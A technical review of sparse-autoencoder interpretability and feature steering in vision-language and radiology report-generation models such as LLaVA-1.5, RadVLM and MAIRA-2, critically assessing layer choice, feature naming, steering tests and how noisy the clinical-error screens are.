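A dictionary can describe the image encoder's vectors or the language decoder's activations. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) trained a nested dictionary on patch vectors from the image encoder of CLIP, a general image-text model. They inserted the dictionary between that encoder and the language model in LLaVA-1.5, and steered LLaVA-1.5 by fixing one feature at a chosen value for every patch.

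Given a blank white image and a request for a love poem, the model at first wrote about love. As the researchers increased a pencil feature, the poem gained pencil-like details and finally described only pencils. Negative values had the opposite effect. Given a photo of knives and strawberries on a cutting board, the model described the knives as wooden utensils and then omitted them as the researchers lowered a knife feature. It still mentioned the board and the strawberries.

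Pach and colleagues also asked for one-word descriptions and measured how well each word matched the images that most activate the steered feature. Steering raised the average similarity from 0.21 to 0.26, an increase of about half the gap between random pairs of images and class names (0.185) and correct pairs (0.283). The score shows that the target concept tends to appear, but the evidence that steering preserves other content comes from a few example photos.

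The knives were really in the photo, so the same edit on an X-ray could delete a real finding as easily as a false one. Image-encoder features are therefore suited to correcting errors of perception, if researchers can tell when the perception is wrong. Invented comparisons come from reporting habits, so the language decoder is a more natural place to look for them. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues worked on the decoder and suggest combining the two approaches.

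### Choosing a layer: the case of RadVLM

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues trained a separate Top-K dictionary, with 32,768 features and k = 64, for each of ten RadVLM layers. They then edited four of those layers.

| Layer | Cosine between activation and reconstruction | Features that never fire | Average activation length | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.993 | 63.9% | 8 | No |
| 4 | 0.992 | 78.0% | 22 | No |
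| 8 | 0.985 | 77.3% | 31 | Yes |
| 12 | 0.981 | 81.7% | 38 | No |
| 16 | 0.982 | 81.9% | 49 | Yes |
| 20 | 0.974 | 82.6% | 64 | Yes |
| 24 | 0.969 | 84.6% | 128 | Yes |
| 28 | 0.970 | 83.1% | 244 | No |
| 32 | 0.980 | 82.5% | 510 | No |
| 35 | 0.994 | 82.4% | 1,412 | No |

The researchers avoid the late layers because activation length grows from 8 at the start to 1,412 at the end. They argue that an edit of fixed size would have little effect there, and that raising the strength enough to compensate would break the text. This is a good argument about a fixed steering vector, but it is less convincing for a dictionary edit, which removes or doubles a part of the activation itself, because that part should usually be larger when the activation is longer. The researchers compared the four layers only with subsets of those four, so late layers may work better than they assume.

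They also give poor reconstruction as a reason for skipping layers 0 and 4, but these layers have two of the three highest cosines in the table. Their other reason, that early layers mainly encode word position and grammar, is more plausible. They left out layer 12, which looked as good as its neighbours, to save about five processor hours of testing.

The cosines of 0.97 to 0.99 are limited evidence that the dictionary is accurate. Cosine ignores length, and it stays high whenever activations share a large component, even if the dictionary misses what distinguishes one finding from another.

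The dead features are a bigger concern. Only about 5,000 to 7,400 features ever fire in each edited layer, and the activation itself has 4,096 numbers. The dictionary was meant to be eight times as wide as the activation but is in effect less than twice as wide, so it has limited room to separate overlapping concepts.

### Which tokens, how many features and how to include rare findings

Nooralahzadeh et al. recorded an activation for every token as RadVLM generated its reports. This suits steering, which acts on tokens, and it means the dictionary was trained on the model's mistakes as well as its correct sentences. Renzulli et al. and Wesp et al. used one vector per image, which is enough for searching or classifying images but can't show which word of a report or which part of a scan activated a feature.

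Wider dictionaries make finer distinctions, up to a point. Pach and colleagues scored each feature by how similar its most strongly activating images are to one another. People agreed with the score in 79% of 1,000 comparisons. As the researchers widened the dictionary from 1 to 64 times the length of the activation, the best features became more focused, but the typical feature improved only until the dictionary reached 4 times that length, and then got worse.

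Sparsity involves a similar compromise. In the same experiments, allowing one active feature per image gave the most focused features but explained only 31% of the variation in the activations, while allowing 50 explained 75%. The right number of active features also depends on how many concepts are present. In one synthetic test that Lamsiyah and colleagues cite, a Top-K dictionary recovered 98.4% of the true features with k = 20 and only 23.4% with k = 50.

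A large k seems to be particularly bad for rare features. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Top-K dictionaries on GPT-2, a small text-only model, and checked whether a feature that fires on a sentence still fires on a paraphrase. Rare features did so 65% of the time with k = 32, 59% with k = 64 and 50% with k = 128, even though reconstruction kept improving. Dictionary width made little difference.

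This happens because a rare feature (one active on 0.5% to 5% of tokens) often barely ranks in the top k, so a small change in wording can push it out. In a radiology model, a pneumothorax feature might fire on one phrasing and not on another. An extra training term that keeps rare features ranked above competing features raised the figure by 8.8 percentage points. The researchers excluded even rarer features from these averages, which might include the features for uncommon diseases.

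Sampling matters because a dictionary can reconstruct activations well and still miss most of the rare concepts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some far more common than others. Four types of dictionary each explained 71% of the variation, but the Top-K version recovered 43% of the true features and the other three only 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones.

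To counter this, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues sampled their 3,000 training studies by type of finding, with a minimum number for each type. But with at most 512 tokens per report, this gave them at most about 1.5 million activations per layer. Korznikov and colleagues used 500 million tokens to train dictionaries on a text-only model, and almost no features were dead in the fully trained ones. Too little data is a plausible reason for RadVLM's dead features, though the two projects also differ in other ways.

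Training on more data would take more computing time. The ten RadVLM dictionaries took less than one processor hour to train, after about six hours of collecting activations. Metzger, Patil and colleagues (2026) report in *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* that dictionaries trained on tens of billions of tokens typically take 500 to 3,000 hours each. Another option is to reuse an existing dictionary. *PSF-Med* (2026) applies one made for Google's general Gemma models to MedGemma. This avoids training a new dictionary, but it relies on general features to capture radiology.

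### Naming features and scoring the names

Training gives each feature a number, not a meaning. Since nobody can inspect thousands of features by hand, researchers usually have a language model name them. Korznikov and colleagues followed a common procedure:

1. Collect up to 15 texts on which the feature fires most strongly.
2. Ask a language model for a short description of what they have in common.
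3. Assemble 100 other texts, half of which activate the feature.
4. Give a second language model the description and ask it which of these texts activate the feature.
5. Use the share of correct answers as the score. Guessing gives 0.5.

For images, Renzulli and colleagues had MedGemma do both jobs. Wesp and colleagues used a different test. They gave MedGemma a feature's images and had it choose between the true description and four taken from other features, so random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

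The score has little random noise. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored one dictionary five times with different random samples and found a standard deviation of 0.004, so a single comparison can detect a difference of about 0.016. However, the score only measures how well a feature's name predicts when the feature fires. A good name does not necessarily predict how editing the feature will change the report.

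The wrong examples can also make the test too easy. It is much easier to tell "abdominal CT" from "brain MRI" than "small effusion" from "thickened pleura", and Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend testing names against near misses like the second pair. Human labels would not always settle a feature's name either. Metzger and colleagues give the example of a feature that fires on chest pain, ST segment and troponin, which one physician might call a heart attack and another unstable angina.

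### What dictionaries have found in medical images

Renzulli and colleagues trained a dictionary on MedCLIP, a model that matches chest X-rays with reports. The dictionary explained 98% of the variation with about 0.2% of its features active at a time, though 30% of its features were dead. It had 21 distinct features whose names scored above 70%, including "Right upper lobe consolidation with possible cavitation", compared with only two among MedCLIP's original numbers.

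This comparison probably makes the dictionary look better than it is. The dictionary has 8,192 features, while MedCLIP's vector has 512 numbers. If the researchers tried to name all of them, they succeeded for 0.26% of the dictionary features and 0.39% of the original numbers. They also measured how widely each feature's correlations spread over the CheXpert findings. The average entropy fell from 2.38 to 2.25, which is like going from 5.2 equally correlated findings to 4.8. Features became slightly more specific, but they were far from having one meaning each.

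Nine of the 21 feature names mention edema, and one combines a severe pneumothorax with "multiple lines/tubes in place". Editing that feature might change the model's output about the tubes as well as the pneumothorax.

Wesp and colleagues studied 909,873 CT and MRI slices using BiomedParse, a medical image model, and DINOv3, a general one. They found that ten features recovered 87.8% of BiomedParse's performance at recognising anatomy and 82.4% of DINOv3's. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, on which guessing scores 0.5 rather than zero. BiomedParse's full vector scored 0.907, so ten features scored about 0.80. That is roughly 73% of the full vector's improvement over guessing, which is still a strong result for so few features.

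In a control with random weights in place of BiomedParse's trained ones, some dictionaries explained up to 91.5% of the variation, but their features scored no higher than 0.651 on the anatomy tasks. The structure that made the features useful therefore came from the image model's training, not from the dictionary method.

MedGemma picked the correct description for 83 of 100 DINOv3 features and 70 of 100 BiomedParse features. The researchers selected these as the most focused features in each dictionary, so the rate for all features is probably lower. The names covered scan type, viewing plane, anatomy and patient characteristics. The collection contains only normal anatomy, so the names were very unlikely to cover disease.

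Neither study edited a model that writes reports. SAE-Rad, an earlier system, did write chest X-ray reports from image-encoder features.

### Criticisms and replies

The most common complaint about sparse autoencoders is that their features don't correspond neatly to concepts. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe two forms of this problem. In splitting, several features share one concept, so suppressing "effusion" might require finding a separate feature for each size and side. In absorption, a specific feature fires in place of a general one. For example, a feature for large left effusions might fire while the general effusion feature, which fires on other effusions, does not. The absence of a feature therefore doesn't prove that the model failed to represent the finding.

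Features can also merge concepts. In Bal's small network, some pairs of inputs lay at opposite ends of one direction, and the dictionary learned a single feature for both. The feature aligned almost perfectly with that direction but fired for only one of the two inputs, so setting it to zero did not affect the other. Adding the feature with the opposite sign still steered the output, however. A search that relies on ablation, or setting features to zero, could therefore miss a direction that works for steering a medical model.

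Bal found such silent matches for 2 of 22 inputs in a well-trained dictionary. In a published GPT-2 dictionary, only 7 of 83 concepts had a close match, and one of those seven never fired. The numbers are small, but the problem occurs even in good dictionaries.

Korznikov and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about learned dictionaries. They trained dictionaries while keeping each direction close to its random starting point, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. These restricted dictionaries scored 0.87 on naming, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones, and 0.73 on a test of editing facts, compared with 0.72.

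The restriction is fairly loose, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 to some useful concept, while two random directions in that model would typically have about 0.02. When the researchers froze the directions completely, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. So learning the directions helps, but high naming scores are poor evidence that a dictionary has found the model's own concepts. Korznikov and colleagues call their results a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

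Better evaluation is difficult. Chanin examined six standard measures of dictionary quality and found that scores on two could get worse as training continued. Most of the other measures couldn't reliably distinguish between similar dictionaries.

One practical defence of a dictionary is that it can be useful even if it doesn't describe the model accurately. Lamsiyah and colleagues accept this but ask for a comparison with simpler methods. In one benchmark they cite, where the task is to steer a Llama model towards a chosen output language, a plain mean-difference vector scored 84.5 and a version built from dictionary features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the dictionary may not be the only cause of the gap.

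They advise trying direct steering first when the target is known, and training a dictionary when the aim is discovery or when many questions can share the same features. By that standard, invented comparisons are a poor reason to train a dictionary, since matching pairs of reports already exist. Missing findings are a better reason, because nobody knows in advance which internal features cause them. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also avoid relying on feature names by switching each feature off and choosing features by how the errors in a report change.

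## Choosing features by their meaning

With a dictionary of named features, you can try to steer a model by finding the feature whose name matches the finding or habit you want to change, then turning it up or down. In July 2025, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues at Microsoft tested this on the report generator MAIRA-2 in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*. It rarely worked cleanly, even though they picked the features most likely to succeed.

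### The dictionary and its names

MAIRA-2 writes the findings section of a chest X-ray report. It takes the current frontal image and can also take a side view, an earlier scan with its report, and the reason for the exam. The researchers trained their dictionary on the residual stream at layer 15 of the decoder's 32 layers, because earlier work on language models had found the most abstract features in the middle layers.

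The researchers ran the model on 158,555 MIMIC-CXR cases. Each image takes up 1,369 tokens, so a case averaged 3,358 tokens, most of them from images. They dropped the fixed wording of the prompt and kept only the last token of each image, since the earlier ones reflect an incomplete image. In one printed example, this left 176 of 4,348 tokens. The training set still came to 34.7 million tokens, over 20 times as many as RadVLM's dictionaries had per layer.

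The main dictionary has 16,384 features, of which 256 are active on an average token. A version four times as wide reconstructed the activations better, but naming all its features would have cost too much.

GPT-4o named 16,299 of the features by the usual procedure, using 50 text snippets for each feature. It then tested each name on 200 other snippets, and the F1 score of its predictions is the name's detection score. The researchers did not show GPT-4o the X-rays because they doubted that general models of that generation could read them.

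Only 288 features (1.8%) scored above 0.75, while 46% scored below 0.5, which Bouzid and colleagues treat as random performance. That baseline is lenient, because when half the snippets activate a feature, a judge that always answers yes gets an F1 of 0.67 (precision 0.5, recall 1). The researchers also found recall consistently higher than precision, a sign that the names were too broad. A score of 0.6 may therefore mean only that the name fits almost any radiology report. Most other projects score only a subset of their features, so it's hard to say whether MAIRA-2's dictionary is unusually bad.

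The best feature names are more specific than the 14 CheXpert observations. They refer to things such as pigtail catheters, hiatal hernias and the use of the word "however". One feature for a raised hemidiaphragm (one half of the diaphragm) fired on only 159 of 500,000 tokens.

But a high score doesn't guarantee a sensible name. One feature scored 0.91 with the name "Presence of double-bracketed image tags". The researchers had replaced each image with a text tag and put double brackets around the token in question, so GPT-4o named the feature after their formatting. The feature probably fires on image tokens and might represent something in the X-ray, but GPT-4o couldn't tell what from text alone. Giving it the report's findings as a description of the image didn't increase the number of well-named features.

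### The steering test

The researchers used the basic edit, with a feature's direction as the steering vector. They tried strengths from 1 to 100 and settled on 10 to turn a feature up and −10 to turn it down. They added the same vector to every token of the prompt and the report, whether or not the feature was already active there. The activations they trained on had an average length of 22.3, so if the directions have length one, as is standard, each edit was nearly half as long as a typical activation.

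The researchers steered 67 features. They started with features whose names scored above 0.85, added some frequently active features that early trials suggested would steer better, and removed a few that seemed to describe the model's input rather than its output. They describe this as a search for the best case, so a feature picked at random would probably do worse.

For each of 7,906 validation cases, GPT-4o compared the steered report with the unsteered one and gave two scores from 0 to 1. The on-target score measures how far the report moved towards the feature's name, or away from it when the strength was negative. The off-target score measures how much everything else in the report changed. The researchers counted any score above 0.1 as a change.

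At strength 10, no feature produced purely on-target changes in more than 11.3% of reports. About 35% of reports didn't change. Off-target changes usually outnumbered on-target ones. For three features (rib fractures, scoliosis and telephone notification), more than half the reports had off-target changes and almost none had on-target changes.

The study reports no control with random directions, so we can't tell how much of the off-target change came from the chosen features and how much any edit of this size would have caused. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, by Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), treats a random direction of matched size as a basic part of any steering test, and Li and colleagues ran such a control for invented comparisons.

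### What happened to the reports

The table gives four of the published examples, all with a strength of 10. Each score in the last two columns is for a single report.

| Feature (name shortened) | Detection score | Active tokens out of 500,000 | On-target | Off-target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Findings without comparison to prior images | 0.79 | 98,759 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Pleural effusions | 0.84 | 5,922 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
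| Notification by telephone | 0.86 | 999 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Clear lungs | 0.87 | 1,761 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

Turning up the no-comparison feature removed the report's comparisons with a prior study, as one would want for a patient's first scan. The steered report described the lung volumes as "low" instead of "lower", and the outlines of the heart and the centre of the chest as "unremarkable" instead of "unchanged". GPT-4o counted this as a perfect edit, but "unchanged" doesn't mean "unremarkable", since an enlarged heart can stay the same for years.

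Steering the effusion feature changed "No pleural effusion" to "a small left pleural effusion". It also changed the interpretation of a patchy opacity at the base of the left lung. The original report suggested a developing infection, while the steered report suggested atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung) and mentioned infection only as a possibility that couldn't be excluded. Atelectasis and effusion often occur together, so the model seems to have added both. The off-target score was only 0.2, although the new interpretation could affect whether a doctor prescribes antibiotics.

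The telephone feature should have added a note that the radiologist had called a colleague, but the steered report instead described a new pneumothorax at the top of the right lung and a new effusion on the left. Radiologists phone about urgent findings, and a pneumothorax is often urgent, so the feature may represent the urgency or the finding itself. GPT-4o named the feature using text that included the 100 characters after each token, so the name could describe a sentence that typically comes next.

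The clear-lungs feature had the study's highest rate of purely on-target change, the 11.3% above. In the published example, the unsteered report described a new opacity that was "concerning for pneumonia", and the steered one replaced it with "The lungs are clear." If the opacity was real, the steered report received a perfect score despite a dangerous omission. The judge, GPT-4o, sees only the two reports and the feature's name, not the image or a reference report, so on-target change measures control over the report and not its accuracy. Turning up a feature for interval change also made the model describe effusions as "new compared to the prior exam", and GPT-4o again gave full marks.

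Turning features down had mixed results too. Setting the interval-change feature to −10 removed a report's closing sentence about no significant change and left the rest the same. Setting the pacemaker feature to −10 left the pacemaker in the report but removed a mention of mild calcification in the aorta.

### Features that steer in both directions

Features that worked well when turned up also tended to work well when turned down. Across the 67 features, the rank correlation between scores in the two cases was 0.90 for on-target scores and 0.71 for off-target scores, where 1 would mean an identical order. Bouzid and colleagues infer that the feature directions stay roughly linear even far below the values at which the features normally fire. A feature that can't add a concept probably can't remove it either.

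Features that fired more often tended to have higher on-target scores, with a correlation of 0.40 across the 50 features that the researchers hadn't added by hand. The researchers suggest that the model learned these concepts better because they appeared more often in training. The correlation is fairly weak, and frequency had no significant link with off-target change.

Broad names could explain part of both correlations. A name like "Interval change in disease findings from prior imaging" covers many possible edits, so the judge has many more chances to see an on-target change, in either direction, than with "Hiatal hernia", which covers very few. Features with broad names probably also fire more often. The study didn't score the breadth of each name, which would be necessary to test this explanation.

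### Why the recipe mostly failed

Part of the low success rate comes from the judge, which counts an unchanged report as a failure even when the report should not have changed. For example, if a report already describes fluid on both sides, turning up the effusion feature should change nothing. The problem is worse for negative steering, because most findings are absent from most reports and so can't be removed.

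The judge probably also inflated the off-target count. One worked example in its instructions gives an off-target score of 0.2, which is above the cut-off, to a report that omits "focal consolidation" but still calls the lungs clear. The instructions are also inconsistent, because they define the off-target score as the degree to which the rest "stayed unchanged" but assign 0 to no change. The worked examples may have cleared this up. When the original report was just "No significant interval change", any fuller report counted as a large off-target change.

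Still, flaws in the judge can't explain an invented pneumothorax, or why steering the scoliosis feature almost never added scoliosis to a report. Few reports mention scoliosis, so there was plenty of room to add it. In the published example, the steered report instead mentioned sarcoidosis (an inflammatory disease) and wires from heart surgery.

The invented findings more likely came from editing too many tokens. The dictionary was trained on only 4% of the tokens in the printed example, but the researchers added its directions to all of them, including more than a thousand tokens per image of a type it wasn't trained on. This could have distorted the information the decoder draws from the X-ray. Steering only the report's tokens would test this explanation. Bouzid and colleagues didn't try this, but they suggest that better methods should account for which tokens to edit and by how much.

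The researchers accidentally reversed the sizes of the dictionary's nested groups, so the innermost group, which should hold a few broad concepts, contained half of all features. They think this made the features slightly less interpretable but doubt that it mattered much for steering. Some concepts were also split across features. Among the 61 features that scored above 0.85, the researchers found seven apparent repeats, including two for atelectasis. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that split features tend to steer about equally well, and suggests using them together instead of taking only the top-scoring ones.

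The large number of active features may have made the names less useful for choosing features. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 dictionaries on three text-only models and compared each dictionary's naming score with its steering score. The dictionary with the better naming score also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. The figure was 77% for dictionaries with about 50 active features per token and 59% for those with 160 or 320. MAIRA-2's 256 falls between those last two values. The experiment compared whole dictionaries, so it doesn't directly show how well names predict steering success within one dictionary.

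### Names describe when a feature fires

The best-supported explanation is that a feature's name describes when it fires, while steering depends on how it changes the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the two separately in Google's text-only Gemma 2 models. They projected each feature's direction onto the vocabulary to get the 20 tokens it should promote. A feature's input score is the share of its most activating tokens that appear in this list. Its output score is the rise in probability of the highest-ranked token from the list when the feature is amplified after the neutral opening "In my experience,".

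Few features had both high input scores and high output scores. Input scores were high in the first half of the layers and output scores were high in the last third, while features in between tended to score low on both. MAIRA-2's layer 15 is about halfway through the decoder, which may be a good place to find abstract concepts but seems a poor place to find features that directly control the text.

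Selecting features by output score helped even there. At layer 20 of 42 in the larger Gemma model, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average steering score from 0.29 to 0.55, on a scale from 0 to 2. At layer 31, it rose from 0.39 to 0.47. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, but they compare their results with lower scores that another team published for unfiltered features. Relative to their own unfiltered features, the gains were 1.9-fold and 1.2-fold.

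Other studies of text-only models support this. Wang and colleagues selected the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token, which improved steering by a further 53% over selection by output score. Among those features, naming scores no longer predicted steering at all. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found a close parallel to the telephone feature. Steering features that looked like disclaimers about being an AI produced a contemplative voice in one model and a collective "we" in another. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), AI agents searched dictionaries for features that matched a concept. Several found features that separated texts almost perfectly, but very few of those steered reliably.

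Names may still be useful for steering, however. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) labelled dictionary features by a different method from the usual one, and steering then matched a standard form of fine-tuning. So the problem may be how researchers usually name features, rather than the idea of choosing a feature by name.

No one seems to have repeated the MAIRA-2 experiment with better-chosen features, although the materials are public. In its *Model Card for MAIRA-2-SAE*, Microsoft Research offers dictionaries with 8,192, 16,384 and 32,768 features, with names for the features in the two smaller ones. It restricts them to research and warns that they may not work well on data from outside MIMIC-CXR. Neither *PSF-Med* nor Nooralahzadeh and colleagues used them. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues overlook the MAIRA-2 study, from ten months earlier, when they describe their work as the first use of dictionary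 steering in medical report generation. But they did choose features by intervening on them, as Bouzid and colleagues had suggested.

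## Choosing features by their effect on clinical errors

Researchers can measure how a feature affects a report without naming the feature. In May 2026, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues switched off RadVLM's features one at a time, had the model write the same reports again, and counted how many clinical errors appeared or disappeared. They then turned down the features that seemed to cause errors and turned up the ones that seemed to prevent them. This test is more relevant than the one Bouzid and colleagues ran on MAIRA-2 because it measures accuracy. However, each estimate rests on only 100 reports, so chance could account for many of the published effects.

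### The screen

The researchers repeated the following steps at each of the four layers they edited:

1. Score RadVLM's reports on validation studies with GREEN and rank them by number of errors.
2. For every feature in the dictionary, compare its average activation in the worst quarter of reports with its average in the best quarter. Keep the 500 or so features with the largest gap in either direction.
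3. Draw 100 held-out validation studies, in roughly equal numbers from four bands of report quality.
4. Set one of the 500 features to zero while RadVLM writes all 100 reports, and count the errors again. Repeat for each feature.
5. Rank the features separately for false findings, missing findings, wrong locations and wrong severities.

The ranking uses the average change in the number of errors per report:

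Δ = (1/N) × Σ (errors in report i with the feature removed − errors in report i with the feature left in)

N is 100, and each feature has a Δ for each of the four error types. A Δ of −0.09 for missing findings means that the 100 reports contained nine fewer missing findings without the feature. Features with a negative Δ are candidates for suppression, and those with a positive Δ are candidates for boosting.

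Testing 500 features in each of four layers on 100 studies produces 200,000 reports. Generating and scoring them took about 20 of the 27 processor hours the whole method needs for one model.

The shortlist covers only 7% to 10% of the features that ever fire at these layers, so the results depend heavily on step 2. A report on a very sick patient gives the model more chances to err than a report on a healthy one. The worst quarter therefore probably contains a larger share of very sick patients, and the shortlist may favour features that track disease or report length rather than mistakes.

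The researchers also tried ranking features by the correlation between their activation and the number of errors, which requires no new reports. They preferred the screen because it measures what happens when a feature changes, but they don't report how the two methods' steered reports compare. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* gives some support for their choice, since the features with the highest statistical scores were not the best ones in tests of several steering methods and tasks.

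### Testing words instead of errors

Selecting features by intervention comes from Arad and colleagues. Their output score takes far less compute than measuring each feature's effect on clinical errors, because it needs only one pass through the model per feature.

In Gemma 2, requiring a minimum output score of 0.01 removed about 60% of the features. Before this filtering, a short steered text contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 words from the feature's own list of 20. Filtering raised that average by about 0.4, and a stricter minimum of 0.9 brought it to between 1.1 and 1.4. Removing the same number of features at random brought no significant improvement, so the gain came from selecting by score and not from having fewer features. The test is partly circular because the same 20 words define both the score and success.

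An output score could replace the activation gap for drawing up the shortlist, since a feature that doesn't affect the output can't correct it. The clinical screen would still be necessary, because a feature that reliably makes a model write "effusion" would score well, and boosting it could make the model report effusions in healthy patients. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) uses a similar two-stage design on text-only models. It keeps the 300 features with the largest increase in firing frequency from neutral prompts to task prompts, then discards those that barely change the next-token probabilities.

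### The edit

Once the lists exist, the edit changes the feature values z into z′ by setting suppressed features to zero and doubling boosted ones. There are two ways to put the result back into the model. To compare them, write the activation as

h = Wz + b + e

where W holds the feature directions, b is the dictionary's constant and e is the reconstruction error.

Full replacement blends the activation with the decoded version of z′:

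h′ = (1 − α)h + α(Wz′ + b)

Substituting for h gives

h′ = h + αW(z′ − z) − αe

The middle term is the intended edit. The last term removes part of what the dictionary fails to reconstruct, at every token, even where no listed feature is active. This can be a large amount, since the cosine between activation and reconstruction at layer 16 is 0.982, which makes the error at least 19% as long as the activation.

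The residual update decodes both z′ and z and adds only the difference:

δ = (Wz′ + b) − (Wz + b) = W(z′ − z)

h′ = h + αδ

The constant cancels and e does not appear, so whatever the dictionary did not capture stays in the activation. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues got poor results in early trials with full replacement, as one would expect if e contains useful information. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse* (2024) describes Gurnee's finding that reconstruction errors hurt a language model's predictions more than random changes of the same size. Follow-up studies found that the difference disappeared with another kind of random change.

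Suppose that two features are active at a token. Feature A has value 2 and direction d1, and it is on the suppress list. Feature B has value 1 and direction d2, and it is on the boost list. The edit changes the values from (2, 1) to (0, 2), so δ = −2d1 + d2. With the strength of 0.2 that worked best for RadVLM, the new activation is

h′ = h − 0.4d1 + 0.2d2

The two features originally contributed 2d1 + d2 and now contribute 1.6d1 + 1.2d2, so the "zeroed" feature keeps 80% of its contribution and the "doubled" one grows by 20%. The best strength was 0.5 for both LLaVA-Rad and CheXOne, a smaller model that its developers had already tuned by reinforcement learning. At that strength, a suppressed feature keeps half its contribution.

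The search covered strengths from 0.1 to 0.5, and both of those models did best at 0.5, so their true optimum could be higher. It is unlikely to be much higher, because the researchers say stronger edits make the reports incoherent. Anthropic found a similar limit in its steering experiments, where a model kept its other abilities within a certain range of strengths but sometimes became unusable beyond it.

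This edit doubles the activation of each listed feature, so unlike a fixed steering vector, it has no effect where the feature is inactive. Boosting can strengthen a weak signal for a rib fracture, but it can't add the fracture to every report.

The screen is an imperfect guide to the edit. It removes one feature at one layer, while the edit for RadVLM partly turns down or up at least 20 features on each list, at four layers at once, and the separate effects may not add up. Boosting a feature also may not improve reports, even if removing it makes them worse. The researchers did test the combination on 200 validation studies. Using both lists at all four layers beat using fewer layers, and each list alone made some score worse on at least one model.

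### Why one list is not enough

Without feature 1925 at layer 16, RadVLM missed 37 more findings across the 100 reports but put eight fewer in the wrong place. The feature seems to prevent missed findings but contribute to location errors. A single label would hide one of these effects, which is why the researchers rank features separately for each error type.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues merge the strongest candidates for each error type into one suppress list and one boost list per layer. An edit can't turn the same feature both up and down, so they suppress any feature that appears on both lists, reasoning that this keeps hallucinations to a minimum.

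For each layer, the table gives the feature whose removal caused the most missing findings and the resulting change in errors per report.

| Layer | Feature | Missing findings | False findings | Wrong locations | Wrong severities | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 23148 | +0.37 | +0.09 | −0.10 | −0.10 | +0.26 |
| 16 | 1925 | +0.37 | +0.15 | −0.08 | 0.00 | +0.44 |
| 20 | 24418 | +0.22 | +0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | +0.17 |
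| 24 | 15720 | +0.27 | +0.08 | −0.02 | −0.09 | +0.24 |

Removing any of these four features made the reports worse overall. Yet each is also among the three strongest candidates to suppress for wrong locations or wrong severities, so the rule as written would suppress all four. The researchers describe feature 1925 as one that the edit amplifies, so their code may not follow the rule as written. The steered model also missed fewer findings on the test set, which would be surprising if the edit had weakened the features that best prevent missed findings. A better rule would add up a feature's effects, perhaps weighted by the harm each error does, and boost or suppress the feature according to the total.

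The minus signs for location and severity errors in the table may appear only because the model mentions fewer findings. A model can misplace a finding only if it mentions the finding. If RadVLM mentions 37 fewer findings without feature 1925, some of those would have been in the wrong place, so the number of wrong locations falls even if the model places findings no more accurately. Dividing wrong locations by the number of findings mentioned would remove this effect.

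The researchers also argue for separate lists because many features have opposite effects on the two kinds of error. At layer 16, removing any one of 80 features lowered false findings and raised missing ones. But of the 500 features, removal lowered false findings for 100 and raised missing findings for 397, or 79%. If the two effects were unrelated, about 79 of the 100 would be expected to do both.

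### How much of the screen is noise

Removing a feature changes the wording of some reports, and a reworded sentence can gain or lose an error by chance. The scoring adds more noise, even though GREEN's language model has to explain each error it counts (*GREEN*, 2024). In one example from Nooralahzadeh and colleagues, GREEN marked "The lungs are clear" as a false finding in the unsteered report but accepted "The lungs are clear without focal consolidation" in the steered one. Both sentences look correct, because the radiologist had seen no focal opacity.

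A rough calculation shows how large the effects of luck could be. Assume that the number of errors in a report has a variance equal to its mean, as it would for rare, independent events. Assume also that 80% of this variance comes from the patient and is the same with and without the feature, while the other 20% is luck. The 80% is a guess, since the researchers don't publish error counts for individual reports. The average error rates come from RadVLM's unsteered test reports.

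With an average of 2.38 missing findings per report, chance variation then has a standard deviation of √(0.2 × 2.38) = 0.69 per report, or 0.069 for an average over 100 reports. The highest and lowest of 500 such averages typically differ by about six standard deviations, or 0.42. The table compares this gap with the published extremes at layer 16.

| Error type | Errors per report | Gap between extremes from luck alone | Published extremes | Published gap |
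|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing findings | 2.38 | 0.42 | −0.09 and +0.37 | 0.46 |
| False findings | 1.60 | 0.34 | −0.16 and +0.30 | 0.46 |
| Wrong locations | 0.31 | 0.15 | −0.09 and +0.06 | 0.15 |
| Wrong severities | 0.27 | 0.14 | −0.11 and +0.05 | 0.16 |

Under this assumption, luck alone would produce nearly all of the spread for three error types and about three quarters of it for false findings. If luck accounted for only 5% of the variance, the expected gaps would halve, and much of the spread would be real. The calculation therefore can't show that the effects are noise, but a Δ of 0.09 for wrong locations or 0.3 for missing findings is unremarkable as the most extreme of 500.

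There is more direct evidence in how often the features fire. These are three of the features whose removal added the most false findings at layer 16, with their activity in 10,000 unsteered reports on 9,951 studies (counting only activations above 2):

| Feature | Change in false findings | Active tokens | Studies in which it is active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15810 | +0.30 | 932 | 43 |
| 5872 | +0.28 | 43,626 | 9,951 |
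| 16965 | +0.27 | 863 | 290 |

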